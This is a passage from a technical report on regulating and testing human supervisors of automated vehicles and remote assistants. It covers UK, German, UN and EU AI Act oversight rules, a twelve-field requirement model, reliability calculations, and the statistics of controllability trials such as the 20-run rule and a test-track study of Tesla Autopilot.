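The UK's no-user-in-charge rules place the duty on a licensed company, which can divide monitoring, advice and calls with passengers among several employees and show that the organisation as a whole is competent. German law requires the supervisor to be a person with specified technical qualifications, though that person can use helpers. A company that wants one control room for both countries would probably have to staff it to the German standard.

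Texas leaves the most to the company. A 2017 law treats the owner of an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, whether or not anyone is on board. A 2025 law requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles and to have a plan for dealing with emergency services. Neither law sets a qualification for remote assistants. After an error like the one involving the school bus, the Texas authorities could enforce traffic law against the company, but they could not cite a standard that the assistant had failed to meet.

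### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN regulation is not yet in force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will be numbered 185 and covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Countries have six months to object from 30 July 2026, the date of the depositary notification (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so the earliest date is around 30 January 2027. A country may also give notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

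In June, UN News reported that the regulation would probably enter into force in about a month, which conflicts with the official timetable. The adoption of two texts at once may have added to the confusion. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as two regulations that begin a developing framework, not a final validation of the technology. The second text is a global technical regulation under a different agreement, used by countries such as the United States and China, which have to write the regulation into their own law.

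UN News reports that the UN's benchmark requires automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The benchmark applies to the driving system, so a company that relies on remote assistants will still need separate evidence that the assistants give correct answers.

### The AI Act and vehicles

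Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) contains the most complete general list of what a human overseer must be able to do. The provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that overseers can:

- understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
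- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

The list would suit a remote assistant well, but most of the Act does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2 exempts products under the vehicle approval laws from nearly all the Act's high-risk duties. Articles 107 and 109 oblige the European Commission to take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules. Article 14 can therefore affect cars through an amendment to vehicle law, such as a future version of Regulation 2022/1426. The AI Act sets no deadline for that amendment, so manufacturers need to watch for it.

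The Commission also has to take Article 14 into account but does not have to copy it, so it could decide that a vehicle which reaches a safe stop by itself needs less human oversight than Article 14 would otherwise require. The Commission does not have to consider Article 26, which requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

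The 2026 amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, but it does not make Article 14 directly binding on type-approved vehicles.

The earlier date may matter more to a control room because it applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which include AI that monitors and evaluates workers. AI that scores remote assistants' answers or speed is not part of an approved vehicle, so it may fall directly under the Act. The people who review those scores would then be overseers under Article 14, although they do not watch traffic.

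### Where the rules set numbers

Several rules set precise limits, but mostly for machines:

| Rule | Figure | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| German remote driving ordinance | 0.2 seconds | Combined video and command delay before the driver must slow down |
| German remote driving ordinance | 80 km/h | Speed during remote driving |
| German ordinance on driverless vehicles | 6 metres | Distance between a vehicle and a person driving it from outside |
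| German ordinance on driverless vehicles | More than 3 seconds | Calculated time to a collision with a road user who has priority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | One death in 10 million hours of operation | An indicative safety target for the automated vehicle |

A tester might misread the three-second figure as a reaction time. It means that a vehicle giving way must keep its time to collision above three seconds, and the manufacturer must justify any exception. The supervisor has no matching deadline for approving a manoeuvre.

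Lawmakers can reasonably argue against a single response time for people, because the time needed depends on the traffic and the task. A limit long enough for the hardest case would be needlessly slow for the easiest, and an average would be unsafe.

The law could still require each company to state, explain and test a time and a success rate for every task, so this argument does not justify having no figure at all. German law already requires something similar for the vehicle. The manufacturer must submit a catalogue of test scenarios and justify how well the tests cover the possible situations, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority then chooses scenarios from the catalogue. The authority could do the same for supervisors without setting one deadline for every road.

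A company can satisfy many of these rules with certificates, training records and a job description until a regulator asks for data on how often interventions succeed and how long they take. Those documents show that a person was allowed to intervene, but an analyst also needs that data to count the intervention in a safety case.

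## Writing the supervisor capability requirements

A supervisor capability requirement is useful only if a tester can show that someone has failed to meet it. A tester cannot do this with "The operator shall intervene when necessary", because people could still disagree after an accident about whether intervention had been necessary. The compliance model for a role replaces such sentences with specific ones in twelve fields, from the person's authority to the date the evidence expires.

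No published standard appears to contain a complete model of this kind. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) reviewed the rules for the remote operator who decides what a driverless car does after an emergency stop. They found that the rules describe the operator's qualifications in some detail but leave the tasks vague. A company therefore has to assemble the model from partial sources.

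### The twelve fields

The example in the table is a remote driver who moves a stopped delivery van out of a traffic lane at walking pace. Most of the figures are invented.

| Field | Bad wording | Good wording |
|---|---|---|
| Role and authority | "Supports the vehicle" | Steers, accelerates and brakes one van. Decides alone whether to start or abandon the move. |
| Triggering events | "When necessary" | The van has stopped in a traffic lane, reports that it cannot continue, and has passed a check of its brakes, steering and cameras. |
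| Deadline | "Promptly" | The move begins within 90 seconds of the request in 95% of requests. During the move, the driver brakes within 1.5 seconds of an obstacle appearing on the screen in 99% of cases. |
| Information supplied | "Suitable video" | Live pictures of all four sides, outside sound, the van's speed, the age of the picture and the reason for the stop. |
| Understanding required | "Is aware of the situation" | Before moving, points out every person and vehicle within 10 metres of the planned path. |
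| Permitted actions and controls | "Takes appropriate action" | Drives at up to 6 km/h for at most 100 metres, to the nearest legal stopping place. Does not cross junctions. Can stop the van with one button. |
| Fitness and availability | "Is fit for duty" | Passes a breath alcohol test before the shift and takes a break after each hour of driving. The workstation checks that the driver is looking at the screen. |
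| Training and licence | "Is suitably trained" | Has held a licence for this class of van for three years and has passed a test of 50 simulated moves, ten of them with faults. |
| Number of vehicles | "A manageable number" | One. No other request appears on the screen during a move. |
| Connection quality | "A stable connection" | Video and command delays together stay below 0.2 seconds. Above that, the van stops. |
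| If the person fails | "The vehicle reaches a safe state" | After half a second without a valid command, the van brakes to a stop, switches on its hazard lights and calls a recovery crew. |
| Evidence and expiry | "Validated" | Test results for this workstation and software version. They expire after 12 months, or as soon as either changes. |

The role field should state what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a "gate" from one who acts as a "switch". A gate must approve a process before it can continue, whereas a switch can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. A remote assistant who must approve a path is a gate, so the vehicle waits if the assistant falls asleep. A Level 2 driver is a switch, so if the driver falls asleep, the car continues with any error it is making. Requirements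 should therefore focus on wrong approvals and long waits for a gate, and on missed errors for a switch.

The role field should also state whether the person assists or drives. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies the work by how the vehicle uses the operator's input. The operator is assisting if the input affects only the vehicle's perception or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The operator's equipment is not enough to identify the role, because an assistant could turn a steering wheel just to show the vehicle whether to go round a dark patch on the road or over it, while the automation does all the driving.

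An assistant's instruction can also create a duty to monitor the vehicle. If the assistant tells the vehicle to drive through a space where the vehicle has detected an object, it may leave its operational design domain and no longer reliably avoid collisions. Shi and colleagues consider continuous monitoring mandatory in that case. A company that considers the call finished when the assistant clicks "proceed" will underestimate the risk and the number of staff it needs.

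Kröger and Brettin provide a useful checklist of triggering events, with nearly 30 reasons for an emergency stop. Some are failures or sudden changes within the operational design domain, such as a sensor fault, flash ice or a dead spot in the radio network. Others arise at the domain's limits. A third group consists of events the designers did not consider. Nobody can list these in advance, so the model needs a default for them. A cautious default is to keep the vehicle stationary if the operator cannot establish why it stopped.

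This default will sometimes be wrong, because a stopped vehicle is not always safe. A car stranded in a fast lane might be safer if it drove slowly to the shoulder, even after losing its backup power supply. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for such partial failures. The field for permitted actions should therefore list the faults with which the vehicle may still move a short distance, the maximum speed, and the person who decides.

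That field should also specify who may release a stopped vehicle. EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows a self-check by the vehicle, an operator's confirmation or both to establish that the cause of the stop is gone. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1:2024, a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. A company relying on the self-check alone could satisfy the EU rule but not the ISO standard.

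The understanding field is the hardest to word because nobody can observe understanding directly. A tester can, however, pause the video and ask the operator where the nearest pedestrian is, or whether the lorry ahead has its hazard lights on. The answers don't cover everything the operator needs to know, but the tester can mark them right or wrong, which isn't possible with a requirement like "is aware of the situation".

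The number of vehicles per person means little without the rate at which vehicles need help. *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* (Schwindt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the companies Ottopia and Einride each assumed ten vehicles per employee. It also cites an estimate by Goodall that fewer than 400 control-centre employees could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers, or more than 9,750 drivers per employee. Goodall's estimate assumes one to ten minutes per request, and the paper links it to a Waymo figure of one intervention every 17,847 kilometres. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, mostly because of different assumptions about how often vehicles need help. A limit on open requests per person and on waiting time is more useful than a ratio because it still works when the call rate changes.

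Evidence needs an expiry date because the vehicle, the workstation and the staff all change. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists without learning whether anyone presses it in time. Experiments are more informative but expensive, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. A reasonable compromise is to check equipment and certificates against a checklist every few months and repeat the experiment after any change that could alter what people see or do.

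### What published requirements and team models add

Writers on control centres disagree on how many jobs the work involves. Schwindt and colleagues reviewed the literature and held an expert workshop, since there were no control centres for highly automated vehicles to study. They divide the work between a dispatcher, who monitors and coordinates the fleet, and a teleoperator, who approves manoeuvres or controls a vehicle. Kröger and Brettin assign all of it to one operator, including understanding the scene, confirming that the fault is gone, planning the return to traffic and handing back control.

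Dividing the work between a dispatcher and a teleoperator lets each person specialise, but the dispatcher then has to pass requests to the teleoperator, who may work for another company. Schwindt and colleagues note that this transfer is still relatively unexplored. A company that divides the work should write a compliance model for each role and state what information the dispatcher must pass on and how quickly.

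*Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, a set of UK competency tables for people who operate ships remotely, has a layout worth copying. Each row pairs a skill with the accepted ways of proving it, such as a simulator test, and a criterion for passing. A tester can observe whether some of these criteria are met. For example, the operator must stop the job if the vessel needs more bandwidth than is safely available, and a handover between control positions must not cause a loss of control. Other criteria require only that the operator "correctly identifies" something. The entries on connections and handovers also set no deadline or success rate, and a version for road vehicles would need both.

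For road vehicles, the British Standards Institution (BSI) guide *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* covers the selection, training, continued competence, workstations and management of remote operators. For now, it is limited to development tests and advanced trials. A companion guide, BSI Flex 1886, covers the technical parameters of remote operation, including the connection. The compliance model should combine the requirements for the operator and the connection, because a slow connection leaves the operator less time to act.

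Andersson and Söderman describe a more general form of this problem in *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles* (2024). They link seven parts of remote operation, including the vehicle's abilities, the operator's tasks and the organisation, and warn that specifying one part in great detail can force the others to compensate. For example, if engineers make a vehicle more cautious about roadworks, it calls for help more often, assistants have less time for each call, and a previously realistic deadline becomes unrealistic. Anyone who changes one field should therefore check all the others. The seven parts come from project experience, and Andersson and Söderman acknowledge that the approach still needs testing in real engineering projects.

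*Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) treats the remote operator and the automation as members of one team. It starts from human reliability analysis, a method from nuclear power and other process industries that estimates how likely people are to make errors. Analysts look for performance shaping factors, such as fatigue, poor procedures or a confusing screen, that make an error more or less likely. The paper applies similar factors to the automation. For example, a dirty sensor or an overloaded computer leaves a car with fewer resources for the task, much as fatigue leaves an operator with less attention.

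This approach helps an analyst find failures that neither side would cause alone. Suppose the car's overloaded computer sends its alarm two seconds late to an assistant who is already handling a difficult call. The car and the assistant might each pass a separate test but miss the deadline together. Correa-Jullian and colleagues present their list of factors as a step towards a model, so a company can use it to decide what to vary in its tests, but it does not yet provide success rates.

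ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, a technical specification on AI, is easy to misread here because it uses "controllability" to mean people's ability to control an AI system, which is unrelated to the classes C0 to C3. According to Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, the specification emphasises observability, transfer of control, the system's reaction to uncertainty and verification of controllability. A certificate based on it would therefore not support a C2 rating.

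### Four conditions as a completeness check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it.
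- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account.

The conditions come from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each condition a given job requires, so the conditions cannot replace the figures in a compliance model. An engineer can still use them to look for missing requirements. The table matches the conditions to the twelve fields and gives a published starting point for each field.

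| Field | Condition it mainly supports | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Role and authority | Causal power, fitting intentions | SAE J3016; Shi and colleagues; Baum and Laux |
| Triggering events | Epistemic access | Kröger and Brettin; UN Regulation No. 157 |
| Deadline | Causal power, epistemic access | UN Regulation No. 157 for drivers; the company's own tests for remote staff |
| Information supplied | Epistemic access | EU Regulation 2022/1426; German remote driving ordinance |
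| Understanding required | Epistemic access | Article 14 of the AI Act; the UK tables for ships |
| Permitted actions and controls | Causal power | German Road Traffic Act; the manufacturer's operating manual |
| Fitness and availability | Self-control | UN Regulations No. 157 and No. 171; German remote driving ordinance |
| Training and licence | All four | German ordinances; BSI |
| Number of vehicles | Epistemic access, self-control | Call rates and waiting times; Schwindt and colleagues |
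| Connection quality | Causal power, epistemic access | German remote driving ordinance; BSI Flex 1886 |
| If the person fails | None; this field covers the case where a condition is missing | UN Regulation No. 157; German Road Traffic Act |
| Evidence and expiry | None directly; it supports the claims in the other fields | Langer and colleagues |

Checking for causal power can expose what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A less obvious example would be a "reject" button that works but makes the vehicle propose the same path again until the assistant accepts it. The test should therefore check what happens after the person presses the button.

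*Don't blame me*, a 2026 study, suggests that missing options also affect how people see their job. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings are about perceptions and do not prove that participants performed worse, but they are still a reason to give an assistant real alternatives to "approve".

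Self-control includes staying attentive as well as sober. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person cannot help daydreaming. Writing "must remain attentive" into the requirements would not help, because nobody could comply. The company has to change the job, perhaps by shortening the monitoring periods or by using a system in which assistants answer requests instead of watching for rare errors.

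The twelve fields cover the condition of fitting intentions least well. An assistant may know that a path is doubtful but approve it because the company rewards short calls. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may avoid overriding it. The role field should therefore state that refusing a path or stopping a vehicle never counts against the assistant, and that speed alone does not earn a bonus. Job design can also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links fitting intentions to motivating and satisfying work, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with ill intent.

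### Why a controllability percentage cannot become a requirement

The requirement for a remote assistant needs a success rate per demand, meaning the share of occasions requiring action on which the assistant takes the right action in time. The 90% from class C2 and the 99% from C1 are unsuitable for the deadline field because they describe a share of drivers. They concern ordinary people who may meet a particular fault once in their lives, and the rating excludes warnings from the item's own safety mechanisms. A remote assistant is trained, depends on such warnings and may answer hundreds of requests a week.

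Suppose an assistant handles 300 safety-relevant requests a week. A 99% success rate, which sounds like C1, would mean three failures a week.

Two teams can also have the same failure rate per demand but different shares of people who fail. Suppose each team has 100 assistants who share the requests equally. In the first team, everyone fails on one request in 100. In the second, 99 people never fail and one fails every time. Both teams fail on 1% of requests, but the first needs better training or a better screen, and the second needs to take one person off the job. A company should therefore set a maximum failure rate for the whole service and a minimum standard for each assistant.

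Human reliability analysis already counts errors per demand. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) dates the field's first methods from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), a study of data storage, defines the human error probability as observed errors divided by opportunities for error. Based on figures from space flight, air traffic control and nuclear regulation, it gives a usual range of 0.001 to 0.1, and of 0.001 to 0.01 for most safety-critical and business applications. These ranges can be used to check whether a target is plausible, but error rates from data centres or reactors may not apply well to people judging traffic through a camera.

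The target itself should come from the harm the safety case can accept:

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable harms per year / (demands per year × share of failures that cause harm)

Suppose each of 3,000 driverless taxis needs an assistant's approval once a week to pass an obstacle through the oncoming lane. That makes 156,000 demands a year. If one failure in 1,000 injures someone and the safety case allows one such injury a year, assistants can fail at most 1,000 times a year, so they must succeed in about 99.4% of demands. If the fleet doubles and the injury limit stays the same, they must succeed in about 99.7%. A controllability percentage would not change with fleet size, which is another reason not to copy it.

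### Multiplying the stages

An intervention succeeds only if the supervisor is available, notices the alert, understands the situation in time and then acts correctly. With invented success rates for the four stages, 1,000 demands would turn out as follows:

| Stage | Success rate among demands that reach this stage | Failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 0.98 | 20 |
| Alerted | 0.99 | 10 |
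| Understands in time | 0.97 | 29 |
| Acts correctly | 0.98 | 19 |
| All four stages | 0.92 | 78 |

The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.92, so the supervisor fails on nearly 8% of demands. Perfect understanding would raise the overall rate only to 0.95. To reach 0.99, a company would need about 0.9975 at each of the four stages, or one failure in 400.

Each figure is conditional on success at the previous stage, so the 0.97 applies only to supervisors who were available and had noticed the alert. A laboratory test in which participants sit ready and wait for a scene to appear can measure this figure, but not how often real staff are at their desks or hear the alarm. If a company instead measures the whole process during normal shifts, its result already includes absent staff, and multiplying it by 0.98 would count them twice.

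A single cause can affect several stages. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as weakening epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose that late at night the four rates drop to 0.95, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.94. No rate drops by more than 0.08, but the overall rate falls to 0.77 and failures nearly triple. If a tenth of all demands arrive in those hours, the average for the whole day is still 0.91, so the requirement should apply separately to the worst hours.

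Fatigue can also cause two assistants on the same night shift to make the same error, so a company can multiply their failure rates only after showing that their errors are independent.

### When a supervisor earns no credit

A requirement combines a deadline with a success rate. If the safety case needs 99% success, the analyst should find the time within which the supervisor takes the correct action in 99% of all demands. If the deadline is shorter than that time, the supervisor gets no credit, and the safety case must hold without any intervention.

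In the invented distribution of Level 3 takeover times used earlier, 90% of drivers take over within 8.8 seconds and 99% within 13.8 seconds. With a 10-second deadline, a 90% requirement would earn credit but a 99% requirement would not.

The percentile has to include requests that the driver never answers. Suppose the driver fails to respond to 0.5% of requests because of sleep or illness, and the other takeover times follow the same distribution. The time needed for 99% success then rises from 13.8 to 15.3 seconds. If 1% of requests go unanswered, no deadline is long enough to reach 99%. Takeover studies that exclude people who never responded can therefore make a supervisor look much better than the safety case should assume.

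About 94% of the drivers in this example would take over within 10 seconds. Engineers can use that fact by redoing the safety analysis with a required rate of 90%, provided that the rest of the vehicle reduces the remaining risk enough. If they keep the 99% target, they should not claim most of the credit for meeting it on the grounds that most drivers are quick. They also should not lower the target merely because the drivers missed it.

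### Two specimens

The first example is for the driver of a Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway whose markings disappear. The second is for a remote assistant who helps a driverless taxi past a stopped lorry. A dagger (†) marks an assumed value, which a company would have to replace with one it can justify.

| Field | Level 3 motorway driver | Remote assistant for a driverless taxi |
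|---|---|---|
| Role and authority | Resumes driving on request or after an obvious failure. May take over at any time. | Approves or refuses a path. The taxi waits for approval, and a refusal never counts against the assistant. |
| Triggering events | A takeover request because of missing markings or a failed sensor; a burst tyre. | The taxi has stood behind a stationary vehicle for 30 seconds† and proposes a path round it. |
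| Deadline | Steady control within 16 seconds† of the request, in 99%† of requests. | A correct answer within 60 seconds† of the request, in 95%† of requests. A wrong approval in at most 1 in 1,000†. |
| Information supplied | The reason for the request, a sound, a vibration in the seat and a clear display of who is driving. | Live pictures of all sides, outside sound, the last 10 seconds† of video, the proposed path and the age of the picture. |
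| Understanding required | Finds the lane from the barrier and the traffic. Checks the mirror and blind spot before changing lanes. | Identifies oncoming traffic, people who might step out from behind the lorry, and signals from police or a school bus. |
| Permitted actions and controls | Steers, brakes or stops on the shoulder. The wheel and pedals override the automation. | Approves, refuses, asks for another path or sends a recovery crew. Does not steer or tell the taxi to ignore an object. |
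| Fitness and availability | Awake, belted and in the seat. May read or type. The car detects closed eyes within 3 seconds†. | Sober and rested, with a break after 75 minutes† of work. The workstation detects an empty seat within 5 seconds†. |
| Training and licence | Car licence and two practice takeovers† before first using the system. | Car licence and a pass in the test for this type of request within the last 12 months†. |
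| Number of vehicles | One. | One open request at a time. The company withdraws taxis if the average wait exceeds 30 seconds†. |
| Connection quality | The takeover request works without a mobile connection. | One-way delay of at most 300 milliseconds†. The workstation blocks approval if the picture is more than 1 second† old. |
| If the person fails | The car keeps its lane for 16 seconds†, then starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. | The taxi stays stopped with its hazard lights on. Another assistant gets the request after 60 seconds†, and a recovery crew sets out after 5 minutes†. |
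| Evidence and expiry | Tests with ordinary drivers who were reading or typing. Expires after 3 years†, or when the signals, waiting time or driver monitoring change. | Staged requests during normal shifts, including nights. Expires after 12 months†, or when the software, workstation or city changes. |

In the driver's specimen, 16 seconds is slightly longer than the 15.3 seconds needed when 0.5% of requests go unanswered. If tests with real drivers confirmed those times, the analyst would credit the takeover only once, in the functional safety concept.

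The car must give the driver those 16 seconds, during which it travels 533 metres. If its camera detects the end of the markings from 100 metres away, the car must keep its lane for another 433 metres without them. If it can manage only 200 metres by following the barrier and the traffic ahead, the driver has 9 seconds, and the takeover cannot be credited at 99%, however good the warning signal is. The manufacturer could give the driver more time by using a map that shows the resurfaced section in advance, or by lowering the car's speed.

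The assistant's specimen sets separate limits for late answers and wrong approvals because a late answer leaves the taxi blocking a lane, while a wrong approval may send it towards an oncoming car. In the four-stage calculation, the 30 failures per 1,000 demands in the first two stages would all leave the taxi waiting. The other 48 could be late answers, needless refusals or wrong approvals, so a test has to record each type separately to show whether the company meets its limit of one wrong approval in 1,000.

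An assistant with those stage rates would also miss the 95% requirement, because the overall rate is 92%. If the company raised availability from 0.98 to 0.995 by adding staff, and understanding from 0.97 to 0.99 with better pictures and training, the overall rate would be nearly 96%. Even then, the assistant would earn credit only for getting a stopped taxi moving safely, not for preventing a collision seconds away.

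## Testing whether supervisors meet the requirements

A company can check a remote assistant's licence by inspecting it, but it has to run trials to test nearly all the deadlines and success rates in a compliance model. For example, to find out whether 99% of drivers regain steady control within 16 seconds, it has to time drivers in a car or a simulator. Small choices in a trial's design can decide whether the supervisor passes.

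### Designing a trial

The tester should first choose the hardest event for which the safety case relies on the supervisor, because drivers who cope with an easy event may fail a harder one. For the motorway without lane markings, a suitable event is a takeover request in a gentle bend, in dense traffic, while the driver is typing. Drivers would perform better on a straight, empty road, but the results would apply to fewer real takeover requests.

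The tester then writes down what counts as a pass before anyone drives. Here a pass could mean that the car stays in its lane for 30 seconds after the request and no other vehicle has to brake. Without a written definition, a tester whose project needs a success can easily pass a run in which the car strays half a metre over the edge of the lane and comes back.

The tester also has to decide in advance which runs are valid. The tester can reasonably discard a run in which the simulator's picture froze, but has to count a run in which the driver fell asleep as a failure, because the requirement also covers sleeping drivers.

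Test participants should resemble the people who will do the job. EUCAR (2022), the research association of Europe's carmakers, advises testers to consider age, gender, social and cultural background, and previous experience with automation. It also wants manufacturers to check that elderly drivers, and drivers with motion sickness or a sudden medical problem, can control a failure. This goes further than an ISO 26262 rating, which is based on a driver who is fit to drive. For a remote role, the participants have to be the company's own operators at their usual workstations, including night-shift operators.

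Finally, the event has to be a surprise. Testers usually give participants a cover story, such as judging the comfort of a new car, and explain the real purpose afterwards. A driver who has experienced one failure will expect another, so each person provides only one valid run, and a test that needs 20 runs needs 20 drivers.

### Simulator, test track or road

| Setting | What it allows | What weakens the result |
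|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Crashes, dense traffic and night driving, repeated exactly | Participants know that they cannot get hurt, and the car's movements feel incomplete |
| Test track | Real braking and steering, with a soft target to hit | There is little or no other traffic, and participants know they are on a test site |
| Public road | Real traffic and real consequences | The tester can create only mild failures, at safe moments, with a safety driver ready to act |

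The choice is easier for remote assistants because they already work at a screen. A recorded scene on their own workstation is much closer to the real job than a simulator is to a real car.

A BMW study shows both the value and the limits of a road trial. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive hands-free on highways in Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat, who had a second set of pedals, made the car drift towards the shoulder twice, first with a takeover request and then without warning.

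In the 18 drives with usable video, every driver steered back, taking between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to react. They reacted more slowly without a warning. The unwarned drift always came second, when some of the surprise had worn off, so the warning's benefit may be larger than the measured difference.

The safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver being tested was attentive and the shoulder was clear. The result is therefore evidence about attentive drivers with a clear shoulder, and cannot show what share of all hands-free drivers would recover. Several cars crossed the lane marking with a wheel, and the safety driver sometimes steadied the car after a driver reacted very strongly. Some of these runs would have failed if passing had required staying in the lane without help.

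In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 participants thought that the system was responsible for the driving, a confusion that had not shown in how they drove. Seven of those eight had never used such a system before. A test needs both beginners and experienced users to detect this confusion as well as the overtrust that comes with months of good experience.

### The 20-run rule

The usual number of participants comes from RESPONSE 3, a European project in which the car industry wrote a code of practice for advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). The project ended in 2006, and ACEA, the European carmakers' association, released the current version of the code as the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009).

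The Code allows three ways to provide the final proof of controllability: a panel of experts from several disciplines, a test with ordinary drivers, or a recommendation by the development team. The last is the weakest because the team is judging its own work. In the test with ordinary drivers, 20 valid runs without a failure count as proof that about 85% of drivers can control the event, which engineers accept as sufficient for C2.

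The figure follows from a short calculation. If a share p of all drivers can control the event, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is p multiplied by itself n times. With p at 80%, 20 successes in a row would occur in only about 1% of trials, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true share is higher. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance:

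pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 runs this gives 0.861, or 86%. To find the number of runs for a chosen success rate, the tester turns the formula round:

n = log 0.05 / log p

The table rounds the answers up to whole runs and adds the larger trials that a tester needs if one or two people fail.

| Success rate to show | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
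| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A single failure has a large effect in a small trial. If 19 of 20 drivers succeed instead of all 20, the observed success rate is still 95%, but the lower confidence bound falls from 86% to 78%.

The 20-run rule also falls short of the 90% controllability usually quoted for C2, because 20 clean runs show it with 88% confidence instead of the usual 95%. A failure that only 88% of drivers can control is C3, but it would still have an 8% chance of passing a 20-run trial.

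A manufacturer that relies on a C2 rating should test 29 participants. The rating can lower the electronics from ASIL D to ASIL C, and testing 29 takes only nine more participants than the rule requires. Defenders of the rule can point out that ISO offers its percentages only as guidance and that the Code is older than the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, but the larger test is still worth doing for so few extra participants.

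The rule also often rejects good designs. If 95% of drivers can control a failure, it belongs well within C2, yet the chance that every driver in the trial controls it is only 36% with 20 drivers and 23% with 29. A team whose design is rejected may be tempted to run the trial again. At a true rate of 90%, a single 20-driver trial has a 12% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of five trials passes is 48%. The company should therefore report every trial it has run. It can also plan a larger trial from the start. With 61 drivers and two permitted failures, a design with a true rate of 95% would pass 41% of the time.

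Testing for C1 is close to impractical. If exactly 99% of drivers can control the event, a trial of 299 people has a 5% chance of ending without a failure. The chance rises to 74% if 99.9% of drivers can control it. Engineers therefore often rely on experts to decide between C1 and C2.

### A test track, a hidden target and 39 drivers

In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, used the 20-run rule to test the supervisors of a real product. On a track in Bad Sobernheim, 20 people drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and 19 drove the same car manually. None had used adaptive cruise control or lane centring before. They believed they were assessing the car's comfort.

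Each participant followed another car for about 30 minutes, at up to 60 km/h. During the last lap, a helper moved a soft crash target from a tent beside the track into the lane. The car in front swerved round it at the last moment, about 15 metres away. A curve in the track made the target visible about ten seconds before the following car would reach it. Autopilot did not avoid the target, and the car's emergency braking alone could not prevent a collision at that distance and speed, so the driver had to brake or steer.

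Wiggerich had set three criteria beforehand. One used the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the target if nothing changed. A system that missed any of the three failed the test.

| Pass criterion | Autopilot, 20 drivers | Manual driving, 19 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hits the target | Failed: 3 collisions | Passed: no collisions |
| The group's average shortest time to collision is above 1 second | Passed: 1.26 seconds | Passed: 3.79 seconds |
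| An observer rates every reaction below 7 on an 11-point danger scale | Failed: 20% rated critical or dangerous | Passed: none |

Autopilot passed the second criterion although half its drivers came within a second of a collision. One driver's shortest time to collision was 6.3 seconds, which raised the average. Without that driver, the average would have been about 0.99 seconds and Autopilot would have failed. Wiggerich himself doubts that the mean is a suitable measure and suggests the median or the lowest quarter. An analyst who rates a hazardous event by the average driver makes the same mistake.

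The result is more persuasive because all 19 manual drivers avoided the target with time to spare, which shows that the event was not too hard for an ordinary person. Many of them slowed down or dropped back when they first saw the target. Most Autopilot drivers waited for the car to deal with it or warn them, although they all had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Wiggerich suspects that they were also reluctant to brake early because braking would have switched the system off.

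The difference in collisions, three of 20 drivers against none of 19, could be due to chance (p = 0.079), so it does not prove on its own that automation had an effect. The difference in time to collision is much too large to be due to chance. The sample is also too small to estimate the success rate precisely. Seventeen of 20 drivers (85%) avoided the target, but the lower bound is only 66%. The 85% in the Code is a lower bound and should not be confused with this observed rate.

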